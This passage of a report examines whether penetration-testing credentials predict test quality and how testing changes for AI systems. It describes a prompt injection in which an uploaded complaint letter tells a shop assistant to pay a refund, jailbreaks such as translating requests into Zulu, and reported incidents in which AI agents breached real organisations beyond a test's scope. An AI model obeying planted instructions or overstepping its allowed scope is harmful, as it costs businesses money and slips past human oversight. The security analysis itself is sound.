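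Questioning candidates in person is another defence. A CSTM candidate might learn from a walkthrough which commands to type, but the assessor will ask why they work and look for signs of coaching.

### AI assistance

Chatbots create a similar problem because they can help a candidate even with questions that have never leaked. OffSec added ChatGPT to its list of banned tools, according to ITPro's *Offensive Security bans use of ChatGPT in cyber security certification exams*. It now prohibits chatbots and other large language models in every examination except OSEE, its certificate for expert exploit developers. For OSCP, the ban also covers the report.

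OffSec reasons that using a chatbot is like getting help from another person, and that typing in exam details discloses them to a third party. It also worries that candidates would rely on AI instead of applying their own method.

The line between permitted and banned AI use is hard to draw. Candidates may use AI features that don't take direct prompts, including Google's AI summaries above search results. A candidate who searches for an error message may therefore read an AI-written explanation of it, but may not paste the same message into ChatGPT.

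The Cyber Scheme also prohibits AI in CSTM, along with report-writing tools and reports prepared in advance. Since 1 March 2026 it has held the technical interview without notes to stop candidates relying on AI, although the practical part remains open book. It publishes all the interview questions, so a candidate could memorise good answers, but the questions about a candidate's own commands are harder to prepare for.

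By contrast, *AI tools and certification exams*, from the training company TCM Security, allows candidates to use AI if they disclose where, why and how they used it, but not to generate their answers. This is closer to how testers may work in future, but the examiner has to trust the candidate's disclosure and may not be able to tell how much of the result came from the candidate and how much from the model.

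A ban on AI makes the examination result a clearer measure of the tester's own ability, but the conditions may not match the job. If a firm's testers use AI every day, a buyer would also want to know whether they notice when it invents or overlooks a vulnerability, and an examination without AI can't show that.

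## How well credentials predict the quality of a test

The evidence that credentials predict good penetration tests is limited and indirect. A direct study would compare how testers with a credential and similar testers without one perform on the same target, but none of the research discussed below does this. Nor does any of it compare certificates with results at work or with earnings from bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders who report flaws. Someone may have made one of these comparisons, perhaps a large testing firm using its own records. But a buyer who trusts a credential today relies mostly on how plausible the examination seems and what the industry thinks of the credential.

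### Measuring a good test

Researchers can measure the quality of a test by how many of the flaws the tester finds, how many false findings she reports, how well she judges severity, how useful her report is and how safely she works.

Suppose examiners plant 20 flaws in a booking website. A tester reports 15 findings, of which 12 are planted flaws and three are mistakes. Her detection rate is 60%, and 20% of her findings are false.

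In a 2013 experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review the code of a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven, and developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Some of them may have been quicker to call something a flaw, so a study that counts the real vulnerabilities a tester finds must also count false alarms against the tester.

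Severity judgement matters because clients usually repair the worst flaws first. Researchers can compare a tester's severity ratings with those of a panel that knows the system, as long as everyone uses the same scale. Commercial testers often use different scales, and clients told Knowles and colleagues that the variety of scoring methods made providers' results hard to compare.

Researchers could measure how useful a report is by giving it to the client's developers and counting how many of the flaws they can reproduce and fix without help. Many reports would probably do badly. Only nine of the 32 providers in the same study said their reports included a proof of concept, such as a command the client can run to see the flaw, and only seven said they analysed root causes. One provider called leaving out this kind of material a "business decision". A client that can't check its own repairs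 may have to pay for a retest, so a skilled tester may write a less useful report because that benefits her employer.

Safe conduct is the hardest part to measure in a small study. Researchers can count outages, attacks on systems outside the agreed scope, and test accounts left behind. But serious accidents are rare, so a study of a dozen tests will probably record none, even if some testers are careless.

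### A fair comparison

A proper study would compare testers with and without the credential who have similar experience. Otherwise, researchers might credit the certificate for a difference between people ten years into their careers and people in their first year. Everyone would attack an identical copy of the target, with the same instructions and number of hours.

The target would contain known flaws of several types, since a website full of database flaws would favour testers who specialise in them. Several targets would be better than one. The researchers would also have to check any reported flaws they hadn't planned.

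Whoever marks the reports shouldn't see the testers' names, employers or qualifications. An examiner who sees "OSCP" at the top of a report may give a vague finding the benefit of the doubt, and the study would then measure the certificate's reputation.

Ideally, the testers would also believe they were working for an ordinary client. Researchers could hire them through normal channels, as Rahaman and colleagues did with scanning vendors, though a university ethics board might object to deceiving individual people. The study should also take place some time after the examination, because predictive validity is about how well the result predicts later work.

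### What a pass implies

Even a good examination passes some weak testers and fails some good ones. To work out what a pass implies, suppose researchers have settled on a definition of a good tester, such as someone who finds at least 70% of the planted flaws. Let *b* be the share of candidates who are good, *s* the share of good candidates who pass, and *f* the share of weak candidates who pass. The chance that a credential holder is good is:

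*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The top of the fraction is the share of all candidates who are good and pass. The bottom is that share plus the share who are weak but pass.

With invented values of *b* = 0.4, *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.3, a group of 100 candidates contains 40 good testers and 60 weak ones. The credential goes to 32 of the good testers and 18 of the weak ones, so 32 of the 50 holders are good. A buyer who picks a holder at random has a 0.64 chance of getting a good tester, compared with 0.4 for a buyer who picks any candidate at random, but still gets a weak tester more than a third of the time.

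If the examination becomes more lenient and *f* rises to 0.6, the number of weak testers who pass doubles to 36. The chance that a holder is good falls to 0.47, although good testers pass as often as before. How informative a pass is depends on the ratio of *s* to *f*. When the two are equal, a holder is no more likely to be good than any other candidate.

Resits can weaken a credential in the same way. Suppose a weak candidate has a 30% chance of passing each attempt, and every candidate is allowed three. If the attempts are independent, about 66% of weak candidates eventually pass, compared with 99% of good ones. The chance that a holder is good then drops from 64% to 50%. In practice the drop may be smaller, because some weak candidates study between attempts and become good testers, and others fail repeatedly for the same reason.

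To prove a scheme's worth, its operators have to show that credential holders are better testers than the people who failed or never applied, not just that most holders are good. If 90% of candidates are good and the examiners pass everyone, 90% of holders will be good, but the examination will have contributed nothing.

Pass rates aren't enough to estimate *s* and *f* either. Half of the candidates pass in the first example above, but half would also pass if the examiners tossed a coin. Estimating *s* and *f* requires measuring candidates' skill independently of the examination, for instance by giving a target with planted flaws to both those who passed and those who failed.

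### From one tester to a firm

Buyers usually choose a firm, and a certificate held by one employee says less about the firm than about that employee. Suppose certified staff do a quarter of a firm's work and the other staff are as good as the market average. Using the first set of values, the chance that a good tester does a given piece of work is:

0.25 × 0.64 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.46

That is barely better than the 0.4 a buyer would get by choosing a tester at random. With the more lenient examination, the figure falls to about 0.42. Either way, the firm could truthfully advertise its certified testers.

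A buyer can improve the odds much more by getting a certified tester assigned to the job. If that person does all the work, the chance returns to 0.64. This is a reason to name the testers in the contract, and to prefer rules like CHECK's, which require everyone on the team to be qualified, over a rule that applies only to the firm.

The assumption about the other staff may be generous. If they had all taken the examination and failed, only 16% of them would be good under the first set of values, and the figure for the whole firm would fall to 0.28. But many good testers never take a particular examination, so a buyer shouldn't assume that someone without the certificate has failed it.

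The quality of a firm's test also depends on how its staff work together. An experienced leader may catch a junior tester's mistakes, or may be too busy to read the report properly. Researchers who observed teams in a cyber-defence competition found that collaboration, experience and a clear division of roles helped to predict which teams did well, but individual certificates cover little of this.

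### Ten professionals on one network

The most informative recent data come from *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025), an experiment designed to compare AI agents with human testers rather than to study credentials. Ten professionals attacked a large research university's computer-science network, which had about 8,000 machines. Each tester received $2,000, an account with a student's permissions and four days of access, and could do up to ten hours of active work.

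The researchers gave each valid finding between one and eight points for severity, and further points for technical complexity. Testers earned more for exploiting a flaw than for only confirming it. For example, a tester who exploited a critical flaw in an outdated Dell server could earn 15 points: eight for severity, two for detection and five for exploitation. A tester who only confirmed the flaw would lose one point instead of gaining the five, and finish with nine.

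| Tester | Certificates listed | Valid findings | Severity points | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | OSEP, OSWA, OSWP | 13 | 44 | 111.4 |
| P2 | Not given | 8 | 45 | 90.0 |
| P4 | GCIP, GICSP, GWAPT | 13 | 64 | 85.8 |
| P5 | OSCP, CBBH, CPTS | 7 | 41 | 68.4 |
| P3 | OSCP | 7 | 39 | 65.0 |
| P8 | CRTO | 4 | 29 | 53.0 |
| P9 | OSWE, AWS Security Specialty | 5 | 24 | 48.0 |
| P10 | CRTO | 6 | 26 | 39.0 |
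| P6 | OSCP | 3 | 18 | 26.4 |
| P7 | OSCP, Pentest+ | 3 | 13 | 25.4 |

All ten testers were professionals who tested the same network for the same fee, yet some made more than four times as many valid findings as others. Together they found 49 different vulnerabilities. The two testers with the most findings each reported about a quarter of that number, and the two with the fewest each reported about 6%. These figures overstate their detection rates, because the network had flaws that none of the ten reported. One was on an old Dell server whose pages their browsers refused to load because its encryption was outdated, but an AI agent got in from the command line.

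Most of the testers found the same two vulnerabilities, but most of the others were each found by only one or two people. A client who hired any one of these testers would have learned about a small share of the network's flaws, and which ones would have depended largely on the tester. The time limit partly explains this. Nobody can examine 8,000 machines closely in ten hours, and ordinary penetration tests usually last one to two weeks.

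Some differences had little to do with technical skill. P1 had studied the university's public systems before the official start. P2 noticed an interesting directory server early on, noted it for later but never went back. Lin and colleagues observed that weaker performers relied too heavily on automated tools without checking the results. Time spent actively working didn't correlate with success.

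The ranking also depends on what the researchers chose to reward. They deliberately gave credit for technically difficult attacks, whereas ordinary penetration testers concentrate on flaws that are easy to exploit. P1 came first overall, helped by 67.4 complexity points. On severity alone, P4 would have won, with 64 points to P1's 44. A client that mainly wants to know about its most dangerous flaws might reasonably prefer P4.

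The ten testers made 71 submissions, of which one was a duplicate and only one was invalid. False findings were therefore too rare to explain the difference between the best and worst testers in this group.

The testers disagreed more about severity. Six reported that a Dell management system still had its default password. The researchers and one of the six rated this critical, while the other five rated it high. P3 found a directory that revealed details of 27,000 users to anyone who asked, and rated it informational, the lowest rating, while the researchers rated it critical. P6 overrated a flaw, calling it critical when the researchers considered it low. P1 and P4 agreed with the researchers on ten of their 13 findings, while P5 agreed on two of seven.

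The researchers saw no unsafe or out-of-scope activity from anyone. This is reassuring about the experiment, but we can't infer much about the testers from ten tests. Even if a quarter of such tests caused an incident, there would be about a 6% chance of seeing none in ten.

### Certificates in the experiment

The four testers who listed OSCP scored between 25.4 and 68.4 and averaged 46.3, while the other six averaged 71.2. But the data can't support the conclusion that OSCP is worthless or even a bad sign.

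The certificate entries for P1, P2 and P4, the three highest scorers, may be incomplete. If all three also held OSCP, the holders' average would rise to 67.5, the other three testers would average 46.7, and the apparent effect of the certificate would reverse.

Experience could also explain the gap. All four OSCP testers rated their overall hacking skill at six out of ten, and everyone else chose seven or eight. Some of the others listed more advanced certificates, such as OSEP. People early in their careers may be more likely to list OSCP because they have nothing more advanced. They would then do worse than senior colleagues even if studying for OSCP had greatly improved their skills.

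Published discoveries might predict performance better. The seven testers who had found publicly recorded vulnerabilities in software averaged 70.7, and the other three averaged 39.1. People who have found flaws in real products would plausibly find more on a real network. But the comparison covers only ten testers, and one of the three said they had found many similar flaws for clients but couldn't disclose them. A rule that relied on public discoveries would penalise testers whose best work is confidential.

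Lin and colleagues say that their sample is too small for reliable statistical tests. A study of the kind described earlier would need about 65 testers in each group to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting a difference between a group in which 64% are good testers and one in which 40% are. At $2,000 per tester, the fees alone would come to $260,000. Comparing testers' exact detection rates, instead of sorting them into good and weak, could reduce the number needed.

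The paper nevertheless defends certificates as "reliable competence indicators", using evidence from the job market. In one survey it cites, 97% of IT decision-makers said certified staff add value to their organisation. Another source ranks OSCP as the sixth most sought-after certificate among employers. These figures show that employers favour certificates, but not whether they are right about certified staff, since an employer can't easily see which flaws its testers miss.

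### Similar exam scores, different results

The experiment allows an unusual comparison of how AI agents perform on something like an examination and on real work. Lin and colleagues built an agent called ARTEMIS, which splits a job among several copies of an AI model and keeps a list of tasks. They first tested it on Cybench, a set of challenges in which the solver attacks a practice system to retrieve hidden text, much as OSCP candidates retrieve proof files.

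With OpenAI's GPT-5, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% of the practice challenges and CyAgent, a simpler agent, solved 45.9%, a difference the researchers attributed to chance. On the university network, however, ARTEMIS scored 53.2 with GPT-5 and CyAgent scored only 19.4. CyAgent scored slightly higher there, 23.6, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, even though it had solved just 35% of the practice challenges with that model.

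Each agent had only one run on the network, and these are 2025 systems, so the exact scores matter little now. Software also fails differently from people. Still, the gap plausibly arises because in the practice challenges, as in the OSCP exam, someone else has already chosen the targets. On a network of 8,000 machines, the tester has to decide where to look, remember what is worth returning to and know when to move on. ARTEMIS was built for this part of the job and made almost no difference on the challenges.

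The researchers later gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws that humans had found and it had missed. With enough help, it found each of them at least once. It could carry out the attacks but hadn't recognised the opportunity. In a separate experiment on code review, many developers also overlooked a common vulnerability, then found it once researchers warned them that it was there. Examination candidates have a similar warning because they know that every machine in front of them has a weakness, which a tester at work doesn't know about any particular machine.

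### Experience and planted challenges

The evidence for using seniority instead of credentials is also mixed. In the 2013 code-review experiment, more experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate or effective. That result may not carry over to penetration testing, because the participants were web developers, the application was small, and reading code for mistakes is a different task from breaking into a running system. Still, it suggests that a scheme should be careful about treating hours of experience as a measure of skill.

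XBOW, a company that makes an automated penetration-testing system, ran an experiment closer to a tester's work. It hired five people from leading testing firms, ranging from a junior to a principal tester, and gave them 40 hours to solve as many of 104 security challenges as they could. The challenges were new, so nobody could look up the answers. XBOW's founder said in an interview with Sequoia Capital, *XBOW CEO and GitHub Copilot Creator Oege de Moor*, that the best of the five solved as many as XBOW's own system, which solved 85%.

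This design solves two problems with the university experiment because the number of challenges was known and every tester faced the same ones. A scheme could use a similar design to compare testers with and without its certificate. But XBOW chose its testers by seniority and reported nothing about the effect of credentials. It also had a commercial interest in how the humans compared with its product.

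Better studies are scarce for practical reasons. Silva, Aviña and Forsythe, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, explain that security experts are few, busy and likely to change jobs, and that organisations are reluctant to let anyone publish research on sensitive work. They collected data from training exercises instead. Exercises are safer and easier to repeat, but researchers still have to show that people who do well in them also do well for a client.

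### What the trade believes

People who work with the schemes generally think they have helped. The people Knowles and colleagues interviewed mostly agreed that the schemes had made British testing firms more professional, and that the bodies behind the individual qualifications did an excellent job of setting and assessing competence. When Lancaster University announced an earlier report from the same project in 2015, it credited CHECK, CREST and the Tiger Scheme with laying the industry's foundations.

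These opinions deserve some weight, because experienced testers see colleagues with and without certificates and probably notice large differences in skill. But many of the interviewees worked for accredited firms, and some represented the schemes, so they had reasons to think well of a system they had paid to join or helped to run.

Clients were less impressed with what they received. Some praised their reports, while others called them "atrocious" or complained that quality varied enormously. Larger clients tended to notice more variation than smaller ones. They usually had more technical staff, so they were probably better at recognising a poor report. A small client's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that it bought a good test.

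One client specifically criticised CHECK reports for failing to explain the root causes of vulnerabilities. At the time, the government reviewed CHECK reports, but CREST didn't audit its members' reports. Nobody seems to have used this difference to find out whether reviewing reports improves them. Researchers could remove the names from a sample of reports by CHECK firms and by CREST members outside CHECK, then ask experienced readers to grade them. The groups' different clients would complicate the comparison, and the grades wouldn't show whether testers had missed flaws, but the exercise would be far cheaper than building a target and hiring 130 testers.

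### Signal, training or filter

If a proper study did find that certified testers were better, it would still need to show why. The examination might identify people who were already good, or preparing for it might make them good. Or it might only exclude people who can't do the job at all, with those who pass varying as much as anyone else.

Researchers could test the effect of preparation by offering a course to a randomly chosen half of a group of beginners, then having the whole group test the same system, with flaws planted in it, several months later. If those who took the course found more flaws, the training works. If they didn't, but people with higher examination scores still found more flaws, the examination measures skill that candidates acquired elsewhere.

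There is a little evidence that schemes change how testing firms run their business. Providers often told Knowles and colleagues that they had adopted international standards for quality management and information security because they wanted CREST or CHECK approval. But better management doesn't necessarily mean that testers find more flaws.

Evidence on individuals is weaker. Dark Reading's *Study* (2013) describes a 15-question quiz on secure coding that Denim Group, a professional services firm, gave to about 600 software developers. Their average score was 59%, and most had received fewer than three days of security training. The firm concluded that good training could reduce vulnerabilities. But the participants were developers, and answering questions about secure code is very different from finding flaws in someone else's system.

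The university experiment fits the idea of a filter reasonably well. All ten professionals found at least one critical vulnerability and made almost no false reports, but their results otherwise varied widely. The four OSCP holders alone had from three to seven valid findings each. However, the researchers had selected all ten for their professional backgrounds, so any filtering could have come from employers, the researchers or the certificates.

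If certified testers do better work, buyers and governments need to know why. If preparing for the examination makes people better testers, requiring the certificate could improve the whole market. If the examination only identifies existing skill, the requirement may mostly move good testers from one client to another and raise their fees. If it only removes the worst candidates, a buyer should use the certificate to draw up a shortlist, then choose using other evidence, such as sample reports and the record of the person who will do the work.

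### A minimum standard

The schemes promise a minimum standard, not a ranking, which is a fair reply to much of this criticism. CREST doesn't underwrite the results of its members' tests, and NCSC tells buyers that CHECK membership is no guarantee.

A scheme can be valuable even if it doesn't show which testers are excellent. Suppose 90% of candidates are competent, 95% of the competent ones pass and 30% of the incompetent ones pass. Then only about 3.4% of certificate holders are incompetent, compared with 10% of candidates, so clients who hire certificate holders avoid some very bad tests. But the examination doesn't help them choose between a tester who finds half of the flaws and one who finds nearly all of them, if both count as competent.

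Firms and buyers often use credentials as more than a minimum, which weakens this defence. A firm that displays a badge on its website wants customers to prefer it to competitors, and a buyer with no other information may treat two badges as better than one. Knowles and colleagues wanted standard definitions of each type of test partly so that clients could hold providers to a minimum level of service. Even a buyer who accepts that a credential is only a minimum can't currently find out what minimum detection rate it represents.

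Testing the promise of a minimum standard would cost less than testing whether certified testers are better than others. CHECK already requires firms to test for all obvious potential vulnerabilities. NCSC or an independent researcher could plant flaws that experienced testers agree are obvious, hire randomly chosen qualified testers, and count how many miss at least one. The approved scanners that certified BuggyCart despite its serious flaws would have failed a test like this. If 60 randomly chosen testers all passed, NCSC or the researcher could be reasonably confident that fewer than 5% of qualified testers fall below the minimum.

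## What changes when the system under test is an AI model

Examiners can measure a tester's skill fairly if they know the target's flaws, give every candidate the same target, get the same result when they repeat an attack, and can tell when an attack has worked. Ordinary websites and networks meet these conditions reasonably well, but AI systems meet them only in part.

An online furniture shop might use a language model as a customer-service assistant that answers questions in a chat window. The model searches a store of documents, including the returns policy and letters uploaded by customers, and writes a reply. It also has tools to look up orders and pay refunds of up to £200. An attacker might upload a complaint letter with a line telling the assistant to refund the order. If the assistant follows that instruction, the attacker gets the money without stealing a password or breaking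 into a server.

### Listing the flaws

Examiners can plant some flaws in this assistant in the usual way. They might let the order tool show any customer's address, or remove the check that a refund goes back to the card used for the purchase. Each flaw is a specific mistake in a specific place, so a marker can check whether a candidate reported it.

The model itself is harder to prepare. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) contrasts common software vulnerabilities, which tend to come from isolated mistakes, with AI failures that people don't predict and often can't explain afterwards. The assistant might refuse the instruction in an English letter but obey it in Welsh, or in English when the letter comes from a grieving widow. Nobody planted these weaknesses or knows how many there are, so examiners can't calculate what share of them a tester finds.

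Examiners also need a rule for counting flaws. If ten differently worded letters all produce a refund, a candidate could claim ten flaws or one. Sinha and colleagues suggest treating an unfixable weakness as a class and each way of exploiting it as a separate vulnerability. An examiner could give marks for each class and none for extra wordings.

Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, commissioned by the UK government, lists common threats such as prompt injection, poisoned training data and model theft. He refers readers to three longer taxonomies and warns that new threats will emerge. A scheme could base its syllabus on these lists, but a marker couldn't use them to determine what a candidate had missed in a particular assistant.

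### Keeping the target the same

If the furniture shop rents its model from an AI company, that company may update the model between one candidate's examination and the next. In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete a simulated network attack that no model had completed before. AISI was measuring the model's skill as an attacker, but the result shows how much a model can change while its name stays the same.

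Examiners can avoid this by keeping their own copy of a model and starting it for each candidate with the same settings and documents, and no memory of earlier conversations. The copy will still give different replies to the same message, because language models normally generate text partly at random. Examiners could switch off the randomness, but that would make the copy more predictable than the models candidates encounter at work.

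### An attack that works one time in a hundred

On the farm grants website described earlier, any tester who changes the application number in the address sees the same neighbour's bank details. But an attack on the furniture assistant may work on one try and fail on the next.

If the malicious letter obtains a refund on 1% of tries, and the tries are independent, the chance of missing the flaw in 100 tries is:

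0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37

Two equally able testers who each try the letter 100 times will therefore often disagree. In about 40% of cases both will see it work, in about 13% neither will, and in the remaining 46% one will report a serious flaw and the other won't.

More generally, an attack that works with probability *p* on each try has this chance of working at least once in *K* tries:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>

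Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, use this formula to show how extra tries make an unchanged attack look better. They point out that the formula may not describe an attacker who adapts after each failure. Good testers do adapt, but two good testers may adapt in different ways, so luck still affects what they find.

An examination could be very unfair if the same attack works on some tries and fails on others. For example, an examination might have ten weaknesses, each of which the right attack exploits on 1% of tries. If candidates get 100 tries at each and need to exploit seven to pass, a candidate who chooses the right attack every time has only a 47% chance of passing. With 300 tries at each, the chance rises to 99.9%.

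It would be better if candidates submitted their attacks and the examiner ran each one 1,000 times against fresh copies of the assistant. An attack with a 1% success rate would work about ten times, and the chance of it never working would be less than one in 20,000. Candidates would still need the judgement to submit a promising attack that they hadn't yet seen succeed.

A low success rate shouldn't reassure the shop, because an attacker can keep uploading letters. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) distinguishes the share of attempts that succeed from the share of scenarios in which at least one does. In several areas, including cyber attacks and influence operations, attempts rarely worked, but a persistent automated search could still succeed in most scenarios. A tester who writes that an attack "failed" therefore has to tell the client how many times she tried it.

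### Deciding whether an attack worked

OSCP candidates open a file on a machine to prove that they got into it. A refund in the furniture shop's payment records is equally clear proof that an attack worked. But if the attacker wants the assistant to write something harmful, somebody has to judge the reply, and the result can depend on the choice of judge.

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. They tried them on three small models with 50 harmful requests each. One jailbreak translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) when the researchers counted every reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, but in four cases (2.7%) when they had another language model check for refusals and grade how specific and convincing the replies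 were. The researchers reviewed 50 final replies from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

A candidate who submitted this attack could get nearly full marks from one marker and almost none from another. Changing the rules could also change how candidates rank. On one model, a jailbreak led another by 32 percentage points, then trailed it by 50 after the researchers changed how many replies each could collect and how one of them searched. The models are too old and small for us to infer much about current ones from these rates, but anyone marking attacks on newer models faces the same choices.

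Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers often draw conclusions from success rates that aren't comparable or don't measure what they are said to measure. Examiners can avoid these problems by defining success in advance, allowing every candidate the same number of tries, and comparing the automatic marker with human markers on a sample of replies before relying on it.

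A definition of success also has to include the assistant's purpose. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, propose that an attacker has penetrated an AI system when he makes it behave, by a feasible route, in a way that defeats one of its operational objectives. In their example, an attacker targets an assistant that sorts security alerts. He plants instructions in a document it retrieves, and it downgrades a serious alert that a human analyst should have seen. The attack compromises no server or password, so a tester who checks only for that would miss it.

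For the furniture shop, the examiner might write down that the assistant must never refund an order the customer hasn't returned. The rule also excludes ordinary mistakes, such as giving a customer the wrong width for a sofa, because they don't involve an attack.

### Harm that a security tester can't judge

Another of Sotiropoulos's examples is a hospital chatbot that gives general health advice and books appointments. A security tester could find out whether it leaks patients' details, but a clinician would have to judge whether its advice about chest pain is dangerous. The advice could be dangerous even without an attacker.

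Sotiropoulos puts the misuse of AI models outside the scope of his guide, although he notes that good security reduces it. Sinha and colleagues recommend that red teams consult psychologists or sociologists about psychological and social harms, and chemists or virologists about help with weapons. A security tester may get a model to give instructions for growing a virus but be unable to tell whether they would work. Testers face a similar problem with replies in other languages. Nguyen and colleagues used software to translate replies back into English, but a fluent Zulu speaker would be better at telling a dangerous answer from nonsense.

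Even specialists may find some answers hard to mark. AI systems outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge in 2025, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a release from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

The OSCP, CREST and Cyber Scheme examinations don't test any of this expertise, and a single certificate probably couldn't. A scheme could instead certify a tester for AI security and require the firm to name a suitable specialist for each other kind of harm it offers to test. CHECK similarly requires separate examinations for leading infrastructure and web tests. The firm would also need a policy to protect its staff, because people who spend weeks getting a model to produce disturbing material can suffer from reading it.

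### How quickly an examination dates

Defences improve quickly enough to change what an examination measures. According to DSIT, the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose roughly 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. The testers could still bypass every system in some way. However, a candidate who beat the older model in an afternoon's examination might make no progress against the newer one in the same time.

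Attackers' abilities have changed just as quickly. No AI model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at them, AISI found. AISI then spent five months building a much harder test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. An OpenAI model solved it the first time AISI used the test, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

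Zero Energy is a test for models, but it also gives people who write exams for humans reason to worry. A practical task that takes months to prepare may, by the time it is ready, be too easy for a candidate with an AI agent. OSCP+ and CREST's CRT both last three years, which looks too long for a certificate in attacking AI systems. The card industry's annual laboratory test is a better precedent.

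Some knowledge will last longer. Researchers have studied adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool an image classifier, for over a decade, and Sinha and colleagues say that defences have improved little. Prompt injection works because the model receives its instructions and the customer's letter as one stream of text, and that cause is likely to outlast any particular wording of the attack. A scheme could test people on principles like these every few years and on current techniques every year.

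### When AI agents do the testing

The Zero Energy results also raise the question of what a personal certificate means if an AI agent does most of the attacking. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The US security company SpecterOps helped AISI build it, and NCSC helped review its security design. The agents had to recover the scrambled password of the research network's main administrator.

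| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the times and costs, and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the run counts. The successful agents worked without human help. They formed theories about the defences, tested those theories with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools.

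The task was easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking, no human defenders were watching the network, and a setup error let the models start with access to internal systems, though without login details. Peter Haigh of NCSC warned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

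The agents also had only one objective and, like OSCP candidates, could stop once they found one route to it. AISI's result is therefore strong evidence that these agents can attack a network, but much weaker evidence that they can test one thoroughly.

Still, firms have a financial reason to use AI agents. A median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, while each professional in Lin and colleagues' university experiment received $2,000. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but a gap that large will tempt firms to leave most of the attacking to agents. A tester's OSCP would then be weak evidence of how well the client's network had been attacked, because she earned it without AI and an agent did most of the work.

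A tester using an AI agent would decide what the agent should test, limit what it can access, check its findings and notice what it has left untested. An examiner could assess these skills by giving her an agent's log with two false findings and a server left unexplored, then asking what she would tell the client and do next.

A scheme would have to assess the agent separately, much as the card industry tests a scanning product in a laboratory. The approval should name the exact model and the software around it, because a firm that replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra would go from failing Zero Energy every time to solving it every time with the same staff.

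The laboratory would also need to run the agent repeatedly. Even 12 successes in 12 runs would leave some doubt about its reliability, since an agent that succeeds 78% of the time would do that about once in every 20 sets of 12 runs. The newer version of Mythos Preview solved one of AISI's two earlier simulated networks in six of ten attempts and the other in three of ten, so a client who paid for one run could easily have seen it fail.

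### Tests that reached real companies

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests whose targets should all have been fictional. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and that all three incidents involved a test environment run by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. Nine days before Anthropic's disclosure, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

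In Anthropic's case, a configuration error had left the models with internet access. *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* (Valverde, 2026) reports that the company blamed a misunderstanding with its testing partner and didn't think the models had deliberately tried to escape. According to *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026), the three models differed in how they behaved once there was evidence that the targets were real. A tester therefore can't count on a model to notice the mistake and stop.

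AISI had its own incident that month. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents went beyond the scope of the test and took action against real people and organisations. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so they hadn't escaped containment. In some runs, faulty instructions had also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within scope.

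AISI shut the exercise down within an hour of the first alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring because nobody had set up live monitoring of the exercise. AISI now plans to add live monitoring, require a reason for giving agents internet access, and check that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

The schemes for penetration testers give less attention to containment, which is understandable when the testers are human. A professional with a list of permitted addresses will usually keep to it and probably stop to ask if a target looks wrong. An AI agent may take thousands of steps overnight with nobody watching, so its limits have to be technical as well as written.

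An examiner could check whether a candidate knows this by giving her a faulty test setup for the furniture assistant, such as one where the refund tool is connected to the real payment service or the document store contains real customers' email addresses. She would pass if she found the faults before starting the agent. For firm accreditation, a scheme could ask firms to name who is responsible for isolation when two companies run a test together, and to provide a record showing that somebody checked it. A second person should probably repeat the check. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, but a setup error gave the models more access than AISI intended.

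### What carries over

Sinha and colleagues believe that the differences between AI and other software do not justify a separate profession. They regard AI red teaming as a specialised form of the red teaming that security firms already do, and point out that these firms adapted to the internet and cloud services without starting again. Attackers take the easiest route, whether through the model or through an ordinary bug in the order tool, so a team that examines only one of these may miss the route an attacker would use.

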